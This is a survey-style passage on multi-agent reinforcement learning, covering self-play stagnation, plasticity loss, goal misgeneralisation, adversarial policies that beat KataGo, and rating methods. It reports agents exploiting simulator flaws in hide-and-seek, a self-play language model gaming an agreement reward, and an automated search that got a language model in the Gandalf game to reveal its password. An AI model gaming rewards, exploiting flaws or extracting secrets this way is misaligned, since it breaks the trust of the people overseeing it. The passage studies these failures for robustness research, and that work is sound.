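A low win rate can result from a weak position as well as from a lack of learning signal. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), a side with one infantry unit faced a side with two. The stronger side soon won every game against a random player, while the weaker side peaked at 35%. The paper suggests that the weaker side rarely saw winning positions to learn from, but its position was also worse.

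*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) reports a collapse that looks like the same problem. Two agents trained together at Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Kujur then removed the first player's options to bet and call, so it had to check and fold to any bet. Its average result fell from −0.041 to −0.926 within about four episodes. When it could still choose whether to call or fold after checking, its average was −0.065.

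This experiment does not isolate the effect of lost training signal, because the first player had no decisions left and no signal could have helped it. Most of its losses came from the opponent learning to exploit its forced play, since it lost only 0.228 a hand against an opponent that kept to an equilibrium policy. When Kujur restored the missing actions, play recovered within four episodes, so the agents could still learn. A cleaner test would leave both players all their actions, make one much stronger, and check whether the weaker one stops improving.

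### Forgetting old skills

Training overwrites a network's weights, so an agent that no longer meets an old strategy can forget how to answer it. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) trained a network to play an asymmetric Nordic board game, and it did worse against its own earlier versions as training went on. They attribute this to forgetting, although cycling can produce the same symptom.

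The first step added rotated copies of board positions and doubled how far back the stored training games reached. The second had the network play 25% of its games against past versions of itself. Each step raised the network's final rating. Because past opponents were tested only on top of the earlier changes, the experiment doesn't show how much they would have helped alone.

The final version still became lopsided. In the last quarter of training, its win rate against past versions fell to 52% as defender and rose to 86% as attacker. The rules may favour the attacker, or defence may be harder to learn.

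### Networks that can no longer learn

Playing old opponents protects a network's existing skills, but the network may still lose its ability to learn new ones. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a fresh network.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard algorithm, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every episode, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

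A small penalty on large weights reduced the damage. The best results came from combining it with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. XLand's training may have had a similar benefit, because each generation began with a fresh network.

The problem also occurs with several agents. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, trained cooperating teams on a series of tasks and then returned them to the first. Even with ample training, the teams did worse than a network that started from scratch. The researchers traced part of the problem to neurons whose updates had become tiny relative to their weights. They measured the activity of neuron $i$ as

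$$u_i = \frac{\|g_i\|}{\|w_i\|}$$

where $w_i$ are its incoming weights and $g_i$ is the gradient that would change them. A neuron is stagnant if its activity over time is less than a quarter of the average for its layer. When the researchers deliberately made more neurons stagnant, errors in a simple game rose, which suggests that these neurons help cause the problem and are not just a symptom.

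The size of the effect varies. *MEAL* (2025) found a notably smaller loss of plasticity over 10 billion steps of multi-agent training, possibly because its networks had a separate output for each task. Late failures can also have other causes. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that unstable estimates of future reward were the main problem in its hardest noisy tasks. *AltNet* describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

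### Running out of new behaviour

Even a network that can still learn needs something new to learn from. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one language model write short Python programs and also try to predict their output. The model was rewarded more for writing programs whose output it failed to predict. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The model learned quickly for 160 steps, more slowly until step 440 by replaying old problems, and then stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1% of its new programs were usable for training, mainly because few were at the right difficulty. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a related failure in which the problem-writer produces degenerate problems while the solver's answers lose variety.

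Neither system is a competitive game, but competitive games can also stop producing new strategies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The agents went through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, and the researchers concede that this environment would probably not produce more. Fewer rounds appeared when the arena varied less.

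A population can keep growing without producing new behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, once the population contains all three moves, every possible policy ties on average with an equal mix of them. Training can then add a hundred more policies without any pressure for them to differ from the first three.

In a larger game, training may be unable to reach some useful strategies. Dharna and colleagues argue that rewarding wins encourages only exploration that quickly helps an agent win, so self-play can get stuck on a strategy that no small change improves. In Digital Red Queen, champions from separate runs also grew more alike in their results, though that may reflect a generally good style of play.

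A flat rating is weak evidence that training has stalled. In the humanoid tag experiment, the agent's rating levelled off after about 5,000 of 40,000 rounds. But at about round 19,000 the pursuer found a way to beat earlier evaders, and much later the evader improved against earlier pursuers. The ratings compared agents only with others from the same league, and Hogg and colleagues think the pursuer and evader were taking turns gaining the advantage.

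### Why rewarding novelty is difficult

Rewarding difference directly does not by itself solve the problem, because someone must decide which differences count. Baker and colleagues tested this in the hide-and-seek arena by rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in. The agents moved boxes a great deal when a "situation" meant only the boxes' positions on the floor, but much less when it also included rotation and speed.

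This probably happens because small differences become an easy source of reward. If each quantity has ten possible values, a box's two coordinates give 100 situations. Adding its rotation and two components of its velocity gives 100,000, and an agent can find many of them by nudging or turning one box. Random noise is the extreme case because it constantly produces new but useless situations.

In Dharna and colleagues' archive method, a language model judges whether a policy is interestingly new, so nobody has to list the relevant features in advance. The model's judgments of what is interesting are based on human writing. It may overlook a technical difference that matters in the game, or accept an old strategy as new because it is described differently.

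### What hide-and-seek taught the agents

The hide-and-seek experiment is also the best-known case of competing agents finding flaws in a simulator. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers scored the opposite, and could not move for the first 40% of each game. Either team could push objects or lock them in place, but the agents got no reward for touching them.

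| What the agents learned | Games played by then | Did it surprise the designers? |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | From early on | No |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million | No |
| Seekers climb in using ramps | About 100 million | No |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million | No |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes ("box surfing") | About 380 million | Yes |
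| Hiders lock the boxes before building | About 458 million | Yes |

The designers thought training was over after the fourth stage, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. In box surfing, a seeker standing on a box grabbed it and carried it along. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves forward even when their feet were off the ground. Locking the boxes was a sensible defence, but hiders needed it only because of this flaw.

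Packt Hub lists other exploits from the project. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the correct angle. Before the designers penalised leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and kept running away with it.

Competing agents are good at finding such flaws in the simulator because they earn reward for exploiting any flaw that helps them win. The resulting skill works in the simulator but is useless where the flaw doesn't exist. The humanoids that learned tag in 2026 also moved oddly, and Hogg and colleagues have not yet worked out which of these movements exploit the simulator.

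Baker and colleagues used five tests to check whether the hide-and-seek agents had also gained general skills. They trained these agents further on the tests and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with novelty rewards. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at two memory and navigation tasks and at placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at counting hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than the agents trained from scratch, even though they had built shelters throughout their earlier training.

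OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill to build shelters but could not use it in other contexts without much more training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competition produces complicated strategies, but only weak evidence that it produces general ability.

### When agreement replaces correctness

A flawed score can mislead training as easily as a flawed simulator. Pu and colleagues rewarded their solver for correct predictions in one version and for agreeing with its other answers to the same problem in another. They ran each version with and without the filter on programs. The model's accuracy before training was about 0.14.

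| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the correct answer | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Agreeing with its own other answers | 0.67 | 0.002 |

Without the filter, the solver rewarded for agreement soon agreed with itself almost every time and was almost always wrong. The solver rewarded for correctness failed instead because its training data filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run, so even good reasoning often went unrewarded. In a simpler programming language where every program had one definite output, that solver stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter. The filter therefore matters most when the generated tasks can be ambiguous.

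### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the simulator and the reward are correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that remain competent in a new setting but pursue a goal other than the intended one. To distinguish this failure from ordinary incompetence, the paper's definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in that setting, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do well.

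Shah and colleagues give a multi-agent example in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that partner too and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past rewards, which contained the information it needed to notice the mistake.

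During training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" led to nearly the same behaviour. The reward never favoured following a bad partner, but the agent never met one, so it never saw how the two rules differed. It was good at learning from another player within an episode but had not learned when to stop trusting one.

The agent's competence made the outcome worse. With its view turned upside down, it got stuck and did little. Agents that do nothing or move at random usually score 0 or 1 in this game, but this agent scored far below that when it skilfully followed the misleading partner.

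The same reasoning applies to more capable agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a separate model of what is rewarding. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Making an agent more robust to new maps and obstacles could therefore do harm unless the intended goal carries over along with the skill.

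These examples don't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues built many of theirs to demonstrate it, although they found the sphere-visiting case in an agent that others had trained for a different purpose.

### Can open-ended systems be kept predictable?

Advocates value open-ended systems because they produce things nobody foresaw, which is also why they are a safety concern. Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition in 2024 under which an observer can learn from what the system has already produced, but the system will always go on to produce something harder to predict. People may therefore understand what such a system has done without being able to say what it will do next. For example, the designers had not expected box surfing, though it was easy to explain once they had seen it.

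*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that training by reward can produce harmful agents, either because the reward fails to capture what people want or because the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. The warning covers AI agents in general, but open-ended training could increase both risks because it keeps creating situations in which nobody has checked the reward or the agent's goal.

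One reply is that varied training is itself a remedy. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. An agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on longer episodes fixed this. The sphere-visiting agent's creators likewise suggest training it with a wider range of partners, so that it learns whom to follow.

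This works only if training includes the difference that later matters, and Shah and colleagues see anticipating all such differences as a core difficulty. An automatic generator can produce combinations that no designer thought of, but it varies only what its designers allow. For example, XLand's generator produced an enormous number of worlds, but none had a chasm without an exit.

Other proponents rely on containment and on using open-ended search to find flaws. Dharna and colleagues ran all the code their language model wrote in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can affect. They also tested their method on Gandalf, a game in which an attacker tries to make a language model reveal a secret password. The method generated attacks that broke through six increasingly strong defences, and it could then repair the weaknesses it had found. This could help developers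 find flaws before release. But the repairs cover only the attacks that the search discovers, and a sandbox used in training does not limit what a policy does outside it.

A strict filter on what enters training can also help. The experiment by Pu and colleagues was about stability rather than safety, but it shows how easily people could miss a leak in such a filter. They rewarded the solver for agreement and let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. With a 5% leak, agreement and correctness had already diverged on the training problems, while test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. With a 40% leak, accuracy at predicting outputs was 0.004, but the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level. Their filter was also easy to apply, because a computer can check whether a program gives the same output twice. There is no comparably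 simple way to check whether a new strategy is one its designers would accept.

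## Can a far stronger agent still be beaten by an opponent trained against it?

To test an agent's worst-case performance, researchers freeze the finished agent (the victim) and train another policy (the adversary) solely to beat it. Such adversaries have defeated a Go program far stronger than any human.

### What an adversary needs

As with PSRO's frozen opponents, training against a frozen victim is an ordinary single-agent problem. Let $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ be the rule that gives the game's next state after state $s$, when the adversary chooses action $a_\alpha$ and the victim chooses $a_\nu$. From the adversary's side, the rule becomes

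$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha) = T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\,\cdot\mid s)$$

where $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy. The victim is now part of the environment.

Attacks differ in how much access to the victim they need. With black-box access, the attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes but sees only the victim's actions. With grey-box access, it can also run the victim's network on any position and read the output, as anyone with a copy of the program can. With white-box access, it can also read the network's weights.

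To be informative, the attack must also take much less computation than training the victim did. A program wins half its games against a copy of itself, so an attacker who uses as much computation as the victim's developers did may just have trained an equally good player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore report an adversary's training computation as a share of the victim's in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Another sign of a real exploit is that the adversary loses to players whom the victim easily beats.

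### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) needed only black-box access to their victims to train adversaries against them. The victims were simulated robots from Bansal and colleagues, which had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of themselves for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

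In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary learned to block without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner failed to get past. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "blinded" the runner by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
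|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable for the adversary. The adversary must therefore have won by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, because a blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of matches.

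The attack was weaker when the rules limited it. In sumo, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. However, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims, less often than normal opponents did. Four-legged robots, which have simpler bodies to observe, were also harder to exploit than humanoids.

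The runner learned to beat its adversary after further training. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the improved runner and found a new adversary that won by physically interfering with it.

Tseng and colleagues point out that these robots played below human level, so they may have been vulnerable because they weren't very good. Researchers could use Go to test a far more skilled victim.

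### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of positions the search examines per move, called visits, strongly affects how well KataGo plays. Without search, the network they attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player, but with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

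Their adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires grey-box access. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against the full program, so the researchers used a curriculum. The adversary first faced an early version of KataGo without search, and moved on to later versions and then to more search visits whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

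The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hand-written rule about passing, then trained a second adversary, which found the cyclic attack.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures a group and removes it from the board by occupying every empty point next to it. Strong players therefore keep track of how many empty points each group has left.

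The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as a human amateur would. But KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture.

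The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle includes one of the strongest Go players ever built, although the spinning-top hypothesis suggests that cycles become rare among strong players.

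The attack is also simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. People have since used cyclic attacks against several other strong Go programs. Without further training, the adversary itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but both programs are superhuman, and the adversary's search was predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs.

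Wang and colleagues also looked for the fault inside KataGo's network. They compared its activity on a position with a ring-shaped group to its activity after changing one stone to break the ring. The two were similar until the 26th layer, where a few channels differed sharply. Later training against the attack mainly changed those same channels. This suggests that the network handles rings in a specific, faulty way rather than making small errors that happen to add up.

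### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits against a network from May 2023. After further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

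Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had far more of this training. One of their new adversaries used a different method, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid, and KataGo loses the game as a result. Other adversaries won with new forms of the cyclic attack. The one that beat the May 2024 network needed about 290 V100 GPU-days of computation beyond what had gone into an older adversary, compared with about 41,500 for the network itself.

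The second defence took nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. In most rounds, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, and it could still beat earlier ones. But the ninth adversary could still beat the final version of KataGo.

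For a fairer test, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that had not taken part in the contest. They started from an early version of the original attack, which had not yet learned to use rings, and gave it access only to the final KataGo. It learned another cyclic attack. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, this adversary first gets KataGo to build several pairs of stones, with two empty points between the stones in each pair. These shapes are often efficient in normal games, but here they become parts of a large ring.

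The third defence was to use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one. The program played at about the level of top professionals at its highest search settings, but it also lost to a cyclic attack.

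The table gives the main results. The computation figures include the cost of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Victim | Attack | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the victim's | Adversary's wins (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
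| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth adversary | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a new adversary | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round victim, the new adversary's win rate fell sharply when KataGo searched more, and training the adversary for longer didn't help. But KataGo is already superhuman at 512 visits, and the ninth adversary kept winning at much higher settings. The 5% figure also slightly understates the attack's relative computation, because about 77% of the victim's total went into KataGo's ordinary training before the nine rounds began. The new adversary used about a fifth as much computation as the nine rounds alone.

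The vision transformer result is weaker evidence that an attack needs little computation, since the adversary used more than four times as much as the victim. However, most of that had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without training against it. The experiment shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness, but a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

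Tseng and colleagues say a program has human robustness if there is no point in a game where an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs came close to this, because an amateur can counter these attacks almost every time.

### Newer Go programs

Go programs have since moved further towards transformers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid convolution-transformer network against the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. Resisting an existing adversary is also easier than resisting a new one, since KataGo learned to resist the original within months but then lost to a retrained version.

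KataGo's developers switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026, and they describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They rate the networks by matches against other KataGo networks, and warn that this might inflate the ratings slightly. Their public log includes no matches against trained adversaries. The original KataGo also had excellent ratings when the cyclic attack beat it, so the new ratings don't show whether the transformers are any harder to exploit.

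### Searching for bad situations instead of opponents

An adversary usually finds one weakness and keeps using it. To find a variety of weaknesses, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for game situations instead of training an opponent. Their method, MADRID (*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*), uses MAP-Elites, the algorithm that also evolved the Core War programs. They applied it to TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster to play 11-a-side simulated football.

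MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. For each cell and each of 51 reference policies, it keeps the starting position in which TiZero does worst compared with that policy. The reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots supplied with the game. The search takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates TiZero's regret:

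$$\text{regret} \approx V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting position, $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\pi_R$ is the reference policy. $V^\theta$ is 1 if the first-named team scores the next goal, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. If the reference policy scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero playing itself produces no goal, the regret estimate is 1. A new position replaces the one stored in its cell if it has higher regret.

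From random starting positions, TiZero did better than all the reference policies, but in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal when not under pressure. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them with the ball.

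MADRID's search needs no access to the victim's weights and trains no new network. In the 2025 thesis, Samvelyan contrasts this with the compute-intensive tree search behind the KataGo attack. However, MADRID's results are weaker evidence of exploitability, because it can place all 20 outfield players anywhere, and a real opponent might never be able to create such a position. Each regret estimate also averages only four matches, and the search keeps the highest estimates, so some of the recorded regret may be due to luck. MADRID is therefore better suited to showing developers what to fix than to measuring how much an opponent could win.

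### Exploiters in Street Fighter

KataGo and TiZero both relied heavily on self-play. If their weaknesses come from too little variety in opponents, an agent trained with a population should be harder to exploit. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces a platform for testing this on fighting games, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) details the results for Street Fighter II.

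The researchers started all the two-player methods from a policy that had trained against the game's built-in AI. In independent learning, the two players then trained only against each other's current versions. The other methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO and an AlphaStar-style league. The researchers froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Each cell gives the result for the left-hand player and then the right-hand one:

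| How the victim trained | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in AI only | Not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's best left-hand agent was rated 600 points above the one from independent learning, a gap that normally means winning about 97% of matches. Yet exploiters, the opponents trained specifically to beat each agent, beat the two almost equally often. The league had also trained for about 14 times as many steps. More opponents and more training therefore greatly improved average strength here but hardly improved the worst case.

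The test is less decisive for two reasons. The researchers froze single policies, whereas the guarantees of fictitious play and PSRO cover only a mixture of the whole population. An exploiter that faced a randomly chosen member of the population each match might have done much worse. The victims were also far from superhuman. The built-in AI beat most of them, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

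Small differences in the last column mean little, since each is within or close to the variation between training runs. A single exploiter design may also work better against some victims than others. For attacks on an agent's observations, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found that settings that work against one defence often fail against another.

Agents with similar ratings can also differ greatly in exploitability. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. Adding search to the agent caused this gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only one adversary per agent.

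### Is narrow training to blame?

KataGo may have failed because it learned one game from one opponent, itself. An agent that plays only itself shares its opponent's blind spots. If neither side knows how to attack a ring of stones, a network that misjudges one seldom loses because of it. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause, then considered self-play a likely remaining explanation. If self-play is the cause, the attack supports open-ended learning, because a process that kept producing new kinds of opponent might have found the weakness before the attackers did.

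KataGo's training already includes some variety, with many board sizes and several sets of rules. Its network also receives an input that marks moves forbidden for repeating a position, yet it was still vulnerable to the gift attack, which depends on that rule. The rule very rarely changes which move is best, so training probably did little to make the network use this input. Varying the rules helps only if the variation often affects who wins.

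The nine rounds of attack and defence are harder to explain with this thesis. They were a small version of what proponents of open-ended learning recommend, which is training against an opponent that keeps changing to exploit the agent's current weaknesses. After KataGo had trained against nine cyclic adversaries, a tenth beat it with the same kind of attack. Training had therefore included this class of strategy, but KataGo had learned to answer particular rings without learning the general rule that a novice can pick up from a short explanation. An agent that generalises so poorly from one attack to the next might need to train against an enormous number of attacks to become robust.

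An advocate could reply that nine opponents are very few compared with XLand's range of games, especially since each was a retrained copy of the last. Approaching that range in Go would take far more computation, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attacks that need less computation, which would yield a larger and more varied collection. They also suggest trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, a program that approximates equilibrium play in the board game Stratego, but they tested none of these ideas on Go. Robustness might also reduce ordinary skill. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the nine-round version.

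The Street Fighter results suggest that training against a population of opponents isn't enough to make an agent robust, at least at that scale and when the agent commits to a single policy. The extortion results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma also suggest this, because the agent that lost points had trained against a wide range of programs.

All these victims had trained on a single game. XLand's agents trained on many, as the thesis calls for, but they were never tested against an opponent trained to exploit them. The new adversary that beat the nine-round KataGo took about 1,400 GPU-days to train, and a fair test of a broadly trained agent would need a similar effort. It would also have to let the adversary choose which of the agent's games to play, because an agent that is hard to beat in most of them could still lose every time in one.

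## How can robustness be measured when the set of opponents keeps changing?

KataGo had excellent ratings when an adversary that loses to amateurs beat it in 97% of games. A rating summarises an agent's results against a particular set of opponents, so it can't reflect a weakness that none of them exploits. It can also change with the set, even if the agent doesn't, and open-ended training changes the set constantly.

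### How a copy of rock makes paper look stronger

In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three fixed policies wins one pairing, loses one and ties with itself, so all three average 0. Now add a second copy of "always rock" to the pool:

| | Rock | Rock (copy) | Paper | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock (copy) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
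| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Paper now leads and scissors comes last, although no policy has changed. With ten rocks in the pool, paper's average would be 0.75.

Elo ratings have the same problem. Elo gives each player $i$ a rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

After each match, a player's Elo rating rises if the result was better than predicted and falls if it was worse. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. If every pair in the four-policy pool plays equally often, paper ends up about 92 points above rock and 183 above scissors. Elo then predicts that paper beats scissors 74% of the time, but paper always loses.

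Real programs can also form cycles that Elo misses. In data on eight Go programs, a version of AlphaGo that used only its policy network beat the program Zen in every game. Zen won 60% of its games against a version that used only its value network, and that version won 70% against the policy-network version. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo with two extra numbers per player that describe its place in a cycle, and the extended ratings predicted all three favourites correctly. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that copies of an agent can still distort the extended ratings.

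### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. Imagine two players who each choose an agent from the pool and want their choice to beat the other's. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, each chooses at random according to some mixture $p^*$. An agent's rating is its average result against that mixture:

$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s result against agent $j$, or the logarithm of agent $i$'s odds of winning if the game can only be won or lost. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across agents, which is always unique.

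In the pool with two rocks, this equilibrium chooses paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each and each rock with probability 1/6, so the two copies share the weight that a single rock would have had. Paper's rating is 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0, and every other agent's rating is also 0. The equilibrium never chooses hopeless opponents, so beating them doesn't raise an agent's rating. A tester can therefore include every available agent without first removing duplicates.

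Nash averaging can leave out most of the available data, because the equilibrium may put weight on only a few opponents or tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* makes this criticism and adds that users can't give more weight to the tasks they care about. Nash averaging is also a poor guide to average-case robustness, since an agent's results against weak but common opponents may not count at all.

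A small change in results can also make the ratings jump. Suppose A beats B by 1.5 points, B beats C by 1.5, and C beats A by a tiny margin. All three agents are rated 0. If a few more matches turn A's narrow loss to C into a narrow win, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A and B's rating drops to −1.5, although none of B's results have changed.

A Nash average ignores copies of an agent, but it still depends on which strategies are in the pool. If the pool contains only rock and paper, paper has the higher rating, and adding scissors makes all three equal. That change is justified because scissors is a new strategy, but it means that a Nash average doesn't measure how well an agent would do against opponents nobody has found yet.

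### Ratings for more players and other payoffs

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have many equilibria that imply different ratings, and finding even one may take too long.

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the equilibrium with a model of evolution. In the simplest case, everyone in a population uses the same policy until one member tries another at random. If the new policy scores $\Delta$ points more than the old one, it spreads through a population of $m$ members with probability

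$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of selection. With $m=50$ and $\alpha=1$, a policy that is one point better takes over 63% of the time, while one that is a point worse almost never does. A policy's rating is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run. In games with several roles, each role has its own population, and the ratings apply to combinations of policies. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

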